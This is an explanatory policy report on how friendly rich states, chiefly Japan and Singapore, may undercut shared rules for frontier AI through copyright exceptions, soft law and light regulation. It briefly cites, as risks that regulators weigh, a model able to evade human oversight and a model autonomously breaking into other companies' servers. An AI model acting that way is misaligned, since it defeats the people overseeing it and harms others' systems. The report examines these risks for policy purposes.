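# When wealthy allied democracies undercut coordinated AI rules

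## What it means for a friendly state to undercut shared AI rules

Since 2023 governments have tried to agree on common rules for advanced artificial intelligence through summits, declarations, a treaty and a network of public testing institutes. Hostile or isolated states can weaken such rules, and so can rich, friendly states that choose looser rules for developers. In September 2026 leaders of more than 20 countries, including Norway, Germany, Canada and Singapore, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published. It called for mandatory testing, before release, of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level available. The United Kingdom and Japan were not among the first signatories. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States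 and France were not either.

A missing signature may mean little. That same week the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. We need more exact terms to distinguish a government that has weakened a shared rule from one that has only stayed out of it.

A state undercuts shared rules when it adopts a rule, exemption or delay that lets developers avoid a restriction other states apply or are trying to agree on. It defects when it breaks, leaves or refuses to join a shared rule while still benefiting from others' compliance. States often do both at once, but they can do one without the other. A government that writes an exemption its agreements did not foresee can undercut the rules while keeping every commitment it signed. If a government quits a testing agreement but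 keeps an equally strict law at home, it has defected but not undercut the rules, because its developers still can't avoid the restriction. A friendly state is a rich state tied to the others by alliance, trade or shared institutions. Japan and the UK are treaty allies of the United States, and Singapore is a close partner without an alliance treaty. The European Union is included because it makes AI law for its 27 members.

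### What there is to undercut

Most of what governments have agreed on AI so far is soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and pledges that carry no legal penalty. General principles for AI date back to at least 2019, but the summits on the most capable models began at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined a year later. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to build risk-based policies in their own countries. They took on no legal duties and agreed that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a government can pass a very light AI law, or none, without violating the declaration.

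A smaller group met on the summit's second day to discuss testing. The chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten companies that develop or host AI, the EU and ten states: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not listed. The same ten states and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration the following May. If common rules for frontier models have a core coalition, it is this group of friendly states.

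The Seoul texts are also non-binding, but they are more specific. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, again without China, added a statement, which the Australian government republished with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers set no limits, but they went well beyond stating concern by planning to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Their examples of severe risk were a model giving real help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, and a model able to evade human oversight.

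Government institutes called AISIs test advanced AI models. Ten members (Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US) formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to evolving priorities. The network published its first best-practice guide in 2026. According to the UK institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide advises outside evaluators on topics including choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and making results comparable.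 The guide is useful groundwork for a shared rule, but it doesn't require any government to test models or act on a bad result.

One treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, would bind its parties. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024, and Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) lists 21 signatures. The UK, the US, Japan, Canada and the EU have signed; Singapore has not. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* entry shows a single ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then a wait of at least three months before it enters into force, so in early December 2026 it bound nobody. Even in force, it will leave room for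 difference, because each party chooses how to deal with private developers. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine has committed to "other appropriate measures".

The EU AI Act is binding law in all 27 member states. As a market-access rule, it applies to whatever a company sells in the EU, wherever the company developed it. An American or Japanese developer can avoid it by staying out of the EU market, but not by training its model outside the EU. The newest common text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is again soft law. It is a diplomatic statement that the Dutch government published on 10 November, and its signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

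### Training data, compute and release

Three kinds of national choice matter most here, because each bears on where and how a developer builds a frontier model.

To train AI models, developers copy enormous amounts of text, images and code, much of it under copyright. A text and data mining exception to copyright allows such copying for computer analysis, including AI training, without the owner's permission. Japan adopted a broad exception in 2018 that covered commercial uses as well as research, so long as the copying did not unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

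Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. States decide who may buy or rent it, and some apply regulations once the amount used passes a threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, compares these thresholds. The EU AI Act places a model in its "systemic risk" class above 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report only above 10^26. A training run of 3 × 10^25 operations therefore exceeded the EU threshold but not the American one, which President Trump eliminated when he revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the treaty proposals in the review set lower thresholds, from 10^21 to 10^25.

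The last choice concerns release, and it is the hardest to undo. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, so no later rule can recall them. Lawmakers can regulate this kind of release more strictly or more leniently than access through a company's own servers. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not those in the systemic-risk class.

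### How a looser rule does damage

Regulatory arbitrage means placing an activity in a jurisdiction because its rules are looser. In the United Nations University's March 2026 essay *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, argues that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may shift their work to a laxer one. Avoiding safety rules could then become a competitive edge. This is plausible, but the essay names no developer that has done it.

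A developer can engage in regulatory arbitrage without moving its offices or staff. A country's copyright law applies only within its borders, so whether it covers training may depend only on where the computers were. Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK. That does not show that Stability AI chose where to train because of the law, since developers also go where they can find chips, cheap power and engineers. These other motives make arbitrage hard to prove in any single case.

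Other governments may loosen their rules in order to compete. Scholefield and colleagues list this among researchers' main reasons for preferring international agreements to domestic law, because without cooperation, competitive pressure could lead states to neglect safety. A developer's threat to leave, or a minister's fear of one, can be enough to make a government loosen its rules, even if no company relocates. The best evidence would be a government that cites a neighbour's looser rule as its reason for relaxing its own. Two governments loosening their rules in the same year is weaker evidence, because both may be responding to the same lobbyists.

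A coalition can also lose members or credibility it needs. The Council of Europe convention is the clearest example. It is four ratifications short of entering into force, so every signatory that holds back helps keep it out of force for the others. Some absences do more harm than others. According to the same review, checking whether developers comply will probably depend on cooperation along the global supply chain for AI hardware. An agreement without the main chip-producing states would therefore be hard to verify.

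Credibility is harder to measure. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American testing institute, wrote in February that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Most members presumably do the same for their own countries. But if the state with the most frontier developers uses joint testing mainly to defend its interests, the others have less reason to expect it ever to lead to joint limits.

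Finally, restricted goods may reach a rival through friendly territory. A state that bans exports of advanced chips to a rival usually goes on selling them to its allies. If an ally polices resale badly, a broker there can ship the chips onward. If the ally lets anyone rent its data centres, the rival's developers can use the chips over a network without any hardware crossing a border. The restriction can fail even if the friendly government never decided to undermine it and only left its customs service short of inspectors.

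### Telling undercutting from legitimate difference

A state does not wrong anyone merely by passing a lighter AI law. States have different legal traditions, industries and voters, and different rules can work side by side. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) compares China, South Korea, Singapore and the UK, and was funded by the Chinese AI company SenseTime. It describes coordination between different legal systems as a "third way" between fragmentation and full harmonisation. So a charge of undercutting should have to pass a test, and three questions seem to matter most.

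A state can undercut a shared rule only if there is one, or a serious attempt at one. An attempt is serious if it has identifiable parties, a restriction they are considering and some process for agreeing on it. The Seoul plan for risk thresholds meets this test, but the Bletchley Declaration mostly does not, because it allows for national circumstances. Timing also matters. Japan adopted its copyright exception five years before the Bletchley summit, so it cannot have done so to escape anything negotiated there. But a state that keeps or widens an old exemption while others negotiate a limit can be accused of undercutting them.

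It matters whether a country's choice affects others. A rule about testing frontier models concerns everybody, because these models can be sold, downloaded or misused across borders, while a rule about how a country's own tax office may use a chatbot mainly concerns the people who pay tax there.

One part of the test is whether the state sought or gained an advantage. Ministers' stated reasons are evidence, and so is investment that arrives after the change. Either seeking or gaining an advantage should be enough, because a failed attempt can still provoke imitation and an accidental advantage still draws developers away. This is the weakest part of the test in practice because governments seldom admit the motive. Words like "pro-innovation" don't reveal it either, since the Bletchley text also recommends a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach.

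By this test, Britain and Japan did not undercut a shared rule when they did not sign the call in September 2026. The call was arguably a serious attempt at one, but their not signing exempted no developer from anything, and neither country visibly gained by it. A government that joined the Seoul plan and then freed the riskiest models from testing to attract laboratories would meet the test on all three questions.

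Copyright rules should be considered separately because they are often not safety rules. They usually determine whether developers pay authors and publishers, and the Seoul ministers listed copyright under innovation, not safety. A country with a generous copyright exception may undercut other countries' protection of authors without affecting AI safety. Copyright does affect safety in a few situations. Rules on training data sometimes require developers to disclose what they used, which helps evaluators judge what a model may have learned, including dangerous biology. A broad exception can also help attract frontier training to a country that doesn't require testing, though the harm then comes from the lack of required testing.

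### Why a friend's defection differs from a pariah's

Warnings about regulatory havens tend to make people think of outcast states. In December 2024, Japan's ambassador to the United States, Shigeo Yamada, told a Washington conference that gaps in one country's rules could create "AI safe havens" (Combs, *Will AI safe havens undermine global stability?*). Yamada named no country, but he immediately went on to express regret that multilateral efforts had not fully engaged authoritarian states.

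An isolated state makes a poor haven, however, because a developer that moved there would risk losing its supply of advanced chips, its investors, many of its engineers and its customers in rich markets. It would keep all of these if it moved from one friendly state to another. The ten companies in the Bletchley testing statement had their headquarters in the US, the UK or France, and the leading chips depend on firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Looser rules in friendly states are useful to a developer because everything else it needs is already there. But China has its own frontier developers, which don't need a haven abroad, so a large part of the problem would remain even if every friendly state kept to the shared rules.

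Friends are also hard to punish. On 12 November 2026, less than two months after Norway's prime minister headed the list of signatories, which did not include the UK, the two countries signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It expressly creates no legal obligations. It covers the exchange of testing methods between their institutes, shared computing infrastructure and AI for defence. If Norway wanted to penalise Britain for a lax rule on frontier models, it would put its own military and industrial plans at risk, and British ministers would know that. A country that penalises a pariah has far less cooperation to lose. But friends also have constant contact, shared institutions and a strong interest in selling to one another, so persuasion and market-access rules influence them more than they would a state that already does without that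 contact and trade.

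## Japan: free use of training data, a law without penalties, and the change of course in 2026

In 2023 Japan gained a reputation abroad as a haven for training AI because one article of its Copyright Act lets developers copy almost any work for data analysis without asking the owner. In 2025 Japan passed an AI law with no penalties. The government outlined a bill in November 2026 that would add them, but as of early December it was still drafting the bill, so the 2025 law applies unchanged.

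### What Article 30-4 allows

The Diet, Japan's parliament, adopted Article 30-4 in 2018, and it took effect in January 2019. Its rationale is that copyright exists so that authors can charge people who read, watch or listen to their work, and a computer counting word patterns does none of these things. Under the article's "non-enjoyment" test, anyone may therefore use a work, in any way and to the extent necessary, so long as the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let someone else enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example, and training a language model fits because it extracts statistical patterns from a very large number of texts.

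The article is broad largely because of the conditions it leaves out. It applies equally to a university and to a company training a commercial product. Copyright owners have no right to opt out, so a notice forbidding AI training does not by itself make the copying illegal. The developer also does not need to have obtained its copy lawfully. The EU's 2019 copyright directive also permits commercial data mining, but only of works that the developer can lawfully access and whose owners have not reserved the right.

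The exception has two limits. It does not apply if the developer also intends people to enjoy the copied expression, even if data analysis is the main purpose. It also excludes any use that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the nature and purpose of the work and how the developer uses it. A committee advising the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which administers copyright, explained both limits in March 2024 in guidance that does not bind the courts. In the committee's view, the second limit depends mainly on whether the copying competes with the owner's market or closes off a market the owner could enter later.

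Suppose a developer in Osaka subscribes to a newspaper's online archive, downloads two million articles and trains a general language model on them. Copying them would ordinarily need the newspaper's permission, but Article 30-4 waives that requirement because nobody is reading the articles or passing them on. The proviso probably removes this exemption if the newspaper sells the archive as a dataset for computer analysis, since the developer has paid a reader's subscription for something the newspaper licenses to other developers at a different price. It probably doesn't apply if the newspaper sells only reading access. If the newspaper has blocked AI crawlers and evidently plans to sell a dataset later, the 2024 guidance treats getting around the block as likely to fall under the proviso.

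The developer would also lose the exception if it stored the archive so that a chatbot could look up articles and repeat passages to users. The Yomiuri sued the American AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025 over a similar use, the copying of articles to answer users' questions, and the Nikkei and the Asahi followed later that month. If the subscription contract forbids bulk downloading, the newspaper may also have a claim for breach of contract, though Japanese lawyers disagree about whether such a term can override the exception.

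In April 2023 the education minister, Keiko Nagaoka, told a Diet committee that the exception covered commercial analysis and did not depend on where the developer had found the works. English-language websites soon reported, wrongly, that Japan had given up copyright in AI training altogether. Nagaoka was describing a law already four years old, which included the proviso. The article has also never covered what a model produces. Publishing an AI-generated picture that draws on a protected one and closely resembles it can infringe copyright, just as copying it by hand can.

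### Did developers come?

There is no good public evidence that Article 30-4 drew frontier developers to Japan. No leading developer appears to have named it as a reason for training a model there. When OpenAI opened its Tokyo office in April 2024, it cited Japan's leadership in technology, culture of service and community open to innovation. The office sells subscriptions and hires engineers rather than training models.

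The Japanese government's own account suggests the exception did little to attract AI development. On its page about the 2025 law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, the Cabinet Office gives lagging AI development and use in Japan as one reason the law was needed. By then the exception had been in force for more than six years. The state has since turned to funding development. The draft AI budget for fiscal 2026 came to 502.7 billion yen, according to the law firm White & Case in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. About nine-tenths of it was for strengthening Japan's ability to develop AI, and the largest part of that, over 387 billion yen, was for work that included a multimodal foundation model, which handles images or sound as well as text.

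Smaller developers may still have trained in Japan because of the exception, and foreign ones may have considered it when they rented Japanese data centres. Without it, Japan might have lagged further. But the government was complaining six years on that the industry had not arrived, so it is hard to accuse Japan of profiting from a loose rule.

### A law built on cooperation

The slogan for Japan's approach, "Towards the world's most AI-friendly country", was the subtitle of *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), a white paper published that April by the Liberal Democratic Party, which leads the government. The paper had a chapter on safety but put competitiveness first.

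The AI Promotion Act fits the slogan. The Diet passed it on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. It set up an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet under the prime minister, and provided for a national Basic Plan on AI, but it gave the state little power over companies. According to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), from the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, Article 16 has the state gather information on AI, analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Article 7 calls on businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. Companies face no penalty for ignoring either article.

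Japan had no frontier AI law to loosen, so the Act did not free developers from an existing duty. But the government did have a stricter option. In February 2024 a group of lawyers and a law professor working with the ruling party presented a draft on the legal governance of AI, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024). They noted that Europe, the United States and China were moving towards legal regulation of frontier models, and asked whether Japan needed it too. A year later the government's AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI regulation recommended combining existing statutes with guidelines, and advised the government to keep examining whether later risks required more.

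### The case for soft law

Japan also did more than most governments to write shared rules for frontier developers. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it launched the Hiroshima AI process, which that October produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations building the most advanced systems. Under the code, developers should test for risks before and after release, publish what their models can and cannot safely do, and protect model weights from theft. Since February 2025, companies have been able to publish reports on how they follow the code through an OECD system. Both the code and the reporting are voluntary, but the code covers the same companies that a treaty on frontier models would have to cover, and Japan built its domestic guidelines on it.

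Japan also set up its own AISI in February 2024, a few months after Britain and the United States. Japan AISI's factsheet for 2025 lists government guidelines on matters as different as defence research, civil liability and the technical security of AI systems. This variety supports the main Japanese argument for soft law, that officials can revise a guideline in months, while a statute takes years and may be out of date by the day it takes effect. The EU's AI Act came into force more than three years after the Commission proposed it, and ChatGPT appeared in the middle of that period.

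The argument is sound as far as speed goes, but guidelines work only on companies that choose to follow them. By 2026 the Japanese government had evidence that some companies would not.

### The turn, from July to November 2026

The first clear official sign came on 10 July 2026, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government settled the draft of a second Basic Plan. In remarks published by her office (*人工知能戦略本部*, 2026), Takaichi named the misuse of high-performance AI for cyberattacks as a new risk. She announced a stronger AISI and a review of the AI Promotion Act to let the government evaluate such systems. She also promised to fundamentally overhaul rules across all ministries to suit a society that uses AI.

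In August the government adopted a code on disclosing training data. The draft that the Cabinet Office put out for comment the previous December used a "comply or explain" rule, under which a company either follows the code or publishes its reasons for not doing so. The code is not legally binding and does not change Article 30-4. If a disclosure shows that a developer copied a publisher's archive, the publisher has better evidence for a claim under the article's proviso, but it still has no general right to refuse the use of its work for training.

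On 22 October the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, told ministers to press on with the legal review, according to the prime minister's office in *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026). A working group of seven first met six days later. Some members thought the voluntary collection of information under Article 16 worked in some areas but not others, and that it might be time to compel certain disclosures. One pointed out that Article 16 applies only after someone's rights have been infringed, so it is unclear whether the state can ask for a report when harm is only likely. Others feared that companies unable to tell whether a law covered them would become too cautious, or that a law Japan couldn't enforce abroad would burden only Japanese firms.

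On 9 November Takaichi repeated the promise of a review at a French-hosted conference on AI security, but Japan declined to sign the Paris declaration published the next day. On 11 November the working group's secretariat presented its draft. It proposed binding law only where high-performance AI posed one of a few specified risks, and left everything else to existing statutes and guidelines. In the cases covered by the binding law, companies would have to take safety measures and report to the state, which could recommend changes and, if necessary, issue orders backed by penalties.

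A fuller outline followed on 18 November. *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026) reported that the outline added a larger role for the AISI and separated the reports companies must file after serious harm from information the state may demand. The working group wanted penalties only for companies that ignore the state's demands, and rejected direct punishment for anything a company does or fails to do in developing or using AI.

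On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), carrying a report from the Japanese agency Jiji Press, described duties to prevent cyberattacks and report serious incidents, and powers to issue orders and punish companies that disobey. The Kyodo news agency's account, relayed by the Chinese site ITHome in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), gave examples of the safety measures. A model would have to refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and its provider would have to prevent it from autonomously breaking into other companies' servers.

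The size of the penalties is less certain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small technology site Paktechstan, reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), on-site inspections and up to a year in prison for individuals. It also described penalties for false reports and a power to name companies that don't comply. Neither the Jiji report nor the relayed Kyodo one gives any figures, so Faisal's should be treated as provisional until the government publishes the bill.

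If they are right, the fine of 100 million yen is small by international standards. The working group listed maximum fines of 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros in the EU, and one million dollars in California. The threat of prison or public naming would probably matter more than the fine to a company that sells AI services around the world.

### Whom the bill would cover

The bill is aimed at companies that provide powerful AI services. The working group proposed covering a service if its model is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and people in Japan use the service to a certain extent. The group said foreign services that meet both conditions "naturally" fall under the law. Jiji thought the drafters had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, and Faisal added Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The bill does not cover people who merely use AI. A company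 that builds someone else's model into its own product would probably not have the same duties as the model's provider, and the group considered leaving out specialised services with little capacity for harm.

Japan has not yet set the capability threshold. The group's papers compared the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute with the 10^26 in California's law, but gave no figure for Japan. A threshold at California's level would leave out some models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk. One member argued that compute alone would be a poor measure, because developers will need less of it over time to reach the same ability, and that Japan should also test what models can do.

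The timetable is also loose. The government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet, and Faisal gives the target as the 2027 ordinary session, which usually opens in January. The duties would probably start some time after the law passed, since officials would first have to set the criteria and designate companies.

Two features limit what the bill would do for a shared rule on frontier models. First, a company that neglected its safety measures would breach a duty, but the state would recommend changes, then order them, and penalise only a company that still refused. A developer could release a poorly protected model, wait for the order, comply and face no penalty for the months in between. This suits companies that make honest mistakes, but it does little to deter one that is racing a competitor to release. Second, none of the five items in the outline of 18 November is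 a test that a model must pass before release. Google had asked the working group to avoid duties that apply at that stage.

The bill also applies based on whether a model has users in Japan, which makes it close to a market-access rule like the EU AI Act. A developer that trained a model in Japan but sold it only elsewhere would therefore seem to fall outside it. At the first meeting, a member had remarked that Japan's sectoral laws govern AI close to the point of use and that nothing regulates the development and testing of models. The November outline does not clearly fill that gap. The bill would therefore tighten the rules for selling a frontier model in Japan, but not necessarily for building one there.

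### The review of 16,000 rules

While one group drafted penalties, several others looked for rules to remove. On 5 December 2026, *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that the government planned to examine more than 16,000 laws and regulations to make AI easier to use. The government had already invited companies to name rules that stood in their way, according to *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合* (Akinai, 2026). A panel that first met on 24 November is considering which tasks now reserved for licensed professionals could be done by AI, and who is liable when an AI agent makes a contract. It is due to settle its basic approach by the end of the year, according to *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026). On 27 November, the day of the bill outline, the government's regulatory reform council took up robotaxis and the use of AI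 by licensed professions. *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026) reported that the council's recommendations were due around May 2027.

Japan's efforts to tighten and to relax its AI rules mostly concern different things. The rules on whether software may do some of a tax accountant's work, or whether a car may carry passengers without a driver, chiefly affect people in Japan. No frontier AI agreement restricts either activity, so relaxing those rules undercuts nobody. The working group's design uses the same separation, with strict duties for a few very capable models and ordinary law for everything else.

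Privacy is a harder case. On 10 July 2026, the day Takaichi announced the review of the AI Act, the upper house enacted a bill that eased limits on using personal data to develop AI and added safeguards against misuse, as Tuoi Tre News reported in *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). The change affects training itself and might lead a developer to prefer Japan. It could also weaken protection for people whose data ends up in a model, but as with copyright, any damage to frontier safety would be indirect.

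### Why the government changed its mind

The plainest reason the working group gave is that some companies had refused to take part in surveys the government carried out under Article 16. The outline doesn't identify the companies or the surveys. Kyodo's report of the 11 November meeting, in ITHome's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), described the aim as being able to act against bad-faith companies that refuse to talk to the government. The penalties fit this aim well, since they punish a refusal to answer or obey rather than the original lapse.

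It doesn't explain the timing so well, and the growing ability of models is the more likely cause of that. Takaichi spoke of cyberattacks in July, and the working group wrote that worries about AI-assisted attacks, weapons of mass destruction and unexpected behaviour by AI had grown since the start of 2026. Governments usually give public safety as their reason, so these statements alone would be weak evidence. But the bill supports them, because it covers only those dangers and leaves out most of what people dislike about AI.

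Foreign law made it easier for Japan to change course. The group noted that California and the EU already place duties on frontier developers, and it wanted Japan's rules to match theirs so that global companies would not face conflicting demands. The largest foreign providers were already preparing for such duties, so Japan had less reason to fear driving them away. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the group that voluntary measures were insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reports. It also asked that one evaluation and one report count in every country. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, was more worried that a law that didn't reach foreign services would leave domestic companies with the whole burden. Google preferred to avoid rigid rules. The submissions from OpenAI and the Tokyo developer Sakana AI are not public.

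The change of course was also less abrupt than it looks. The 2025 Act required the government to review it as circumstances changed, and three of the working group's seven members had helped write the February 2024 draft on frontier models. The main change in 2026 was that the government took up an idea its own advisers had raised two years earlier. Diplomatic pressure does little to explain why the change began, since Takaichi announced the review two months before other leaders published their September call for mandatory testing.

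If this account is right, the Japanese government proposed a stricter law partly because two larger markets already had one, which runs against the usual fear that governments copy each other's loosest rules. But if the EU or California relaxed its requirements before the Diet voted, ministers would lose one of their better arguments for the bill, and companies that dislike it would have a new argument against it.

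## Singapore: wide freedom to train, voluntary rules and active safety diplomacy

Singapore, like Japan, lets companies copy copyrighted works to train AI without the owner's permission. As of early December 2026, it had no law on frontier models and had announced no bill for one. Yet its prime minister signed the September call for mandatory testing, and its officials have done much to bring researchers and testing institutes together.

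### What section 244 allows

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 came into force in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Section 244 lets anyone copy a work for "computational data analysis", whether or not the purpose is commercial. The definition in section 243 includes extracting information from a work and using the work as an example to improve a computer program, such as using images to train a program to recognise them. *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (Singapore Academy of Law, 2026) concludes that training a language model fits the second part of the definition, because the developer uses texts as examples to improve the model's predictions.

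Edwin Tong, then second minister for law, told parliament in 2021 that such analysis treats works as data points and does not use their expression. The Singapore Academy of Law pointed out that the Act does not limit the analysis to uses that leave expression aside. A model that learns an author's word choice and word order learns from the author's expression, and a developer could hardly separate that expression from the bare information.

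The section sets other conditions, which LawPlayer's *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis* reproduces in full. A developer may use its copy only for the analysis or to prepare for it, and may share the copy only so that someone can check the results or take part in related research. It must have had lawful access to the original, so it cannot bypass a paywall. The original must not be an infringing copy, unless the developer did not know that it was. If the developer took the work from a flagrantly infringing site, it must also show that it could not reasonably have known what kind of site it was. A company that downloads novels from a notorious pirate library would therefore struggle to rely on section 244.

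Section 187 voids any contract term that directly or indirectly excludes or restricts this copying, and section 188 voids clauses that choose foreign law to evade that rule. Tong's reason was that owners could otherwise use contracts to nullify the exception. *Coming Up in Singapore*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, called this approach "much more permissive" than the EU's opt-out. Owners in Singapore can control who gets access to their work, but they have little say over whether someone with lawful access trains a model on it.

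### A website that forbids scraping

Suppose a travel magazine puts its articles online for anyone to read, but its terms forbid scraping (collecting pages automatically with software). A developer in Singapore accepts the terms, then scrapes 50,000 articles to train a model.

If the terms say that nobody may copy articles for AI training, section 187 voids them and the developer may copy the articles anyway. Section 187 also voids a term that allows only non-commercial analysis, and perhaps one that requires written permission before any copying. But the terms might regulate how visitors reach the articles, for example by banning any route except the magazine's own interface. A developer that broke such a term would probably lack lawful access, since section 244 gives breaching a database's terms of use as an example of lacking it. The developer would then lose the exception, and the magazine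 could sue for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract.

A plain ban on scraping is harder to classify because it restricts a way of reaching the pages but also, for anyone who needs 50,000 of them, restricts the copying. The Singapore Academy of Law accepted that the line between access and copying is difficult to draw online. It also doubted that breaching a contract makes access unlawful, because a breach is a private wrong and a statutory illustration cannot widen the section it illustrates. It recommended that parliament amend section 244 to settle the point in the owners' favour. Until then, the magazine can't be sure that its ban works.

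A robots.txt file, which asks automated crawlers to stay away, would not help the magazine much, because compliance is voluntary. The Academy was wary of giving such files legal force, since section 187 would probably void the same request in a contract. A paywall would protect the magazine much better. Technology companies asked the government to let them bypass access controls for data analysis, but it refused, partly to protect the market for licensed training data, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*.

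Japan does not require lawful access, and the force of such terms is disputed there, so the case would depend mainly on harm to the magazine's market. A magazine that sold its archive as a dataset could probably stop the developer. Section 244 has no equivalent safeguard. A subscriber in Singapore who keeps to the access terms may train on the archive, even if the magazine sells training licences separately. Singapore therefore gives more protection than Japan to a publisher that restricts access to its pages, but less to one whose business is selling data. SIIA (2024), an American trade association whose members license scientific and medical works for use in AI models, objected to the voiding of licence terms for this reason.

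### What the law requires and what the government asks

Singapore has no legislation specifically governing the use of AI, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, but general laws still apply. In a parliamentary reply of October 2025, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information listed the data protection, workplace fairness and broadcasting acts (MDDI, 2025). In another reply, on 7 July 2026, it added a law that lets the police disrupt online scams and one against digitally manipulated content about election candidates (MDDI, 2026). A developer must handle personal data lawfully and meet the conditions of section 244, and copyright owners can sue if its model's output infringes their rights. None of the laws the ministry listed requires developers to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before release.

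The government guides companies' use of AI through soft law, meaning tools and guidelines that are not legally binding. AI Verify is a toolkit that helps companies check whether an AI system's results are fair and robust. The Model AI Governance Frameworks are reference guides to deploying AI safely, and the first dates from 2019. The newest, launched in January 2026, covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. It advises companies to require human review before an agent takes high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to tell users that they are dealing with an agent. The government also publishes guidelines on what companies should disclose about chatbots, which the Ministry of Digital Development and Information described as a "voluntary baseline".

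Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, even though the framework is voluntary. If a travel company lets an agent buy tickets without human approval, it breaks no AI law by ignoring the framework. But if the agent buys the wrong tickets, the company can't escape its customers' claims by blaming the software.

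Financial firms face somewhat more pressure. In October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on managing AI risk (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). The guidelines make firms answerable for risks from AI they obtain from other companies. A bank has good reason to follow guidance from its supervisor, whether or not it is legally binding. But the guidelines do not apply to the laboratories that train the models.

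Nor does any AI statute oblige a developer to hand a model over to Singapore's AISI.

### Was there a binding proposal in 2026?

Members of parliament repeatedly asked the government about binding AI rules. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the framework for AI agents into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that uses and safeguards were still evolving, but did not say what would prompt the change. In July, Alex Yeo asked for the risk thresholds behind a government promise to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". The ministry answered that it would consider how companies deploy a system, what harm it could do and whether existing measures work, but it gave no thresholds. When Cai Yinzhou asked about mandatory requirements in August, MDDI (2026) referred him to the July answer.

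One official reason for waiting is that testing standards and technical solutions are "still developing", as MDDI put it earlier in the year. That is a fair reason not to fix a detailed test in law, but a weaker reason not to require any testing, because a statute can let a regulator set and update the method.

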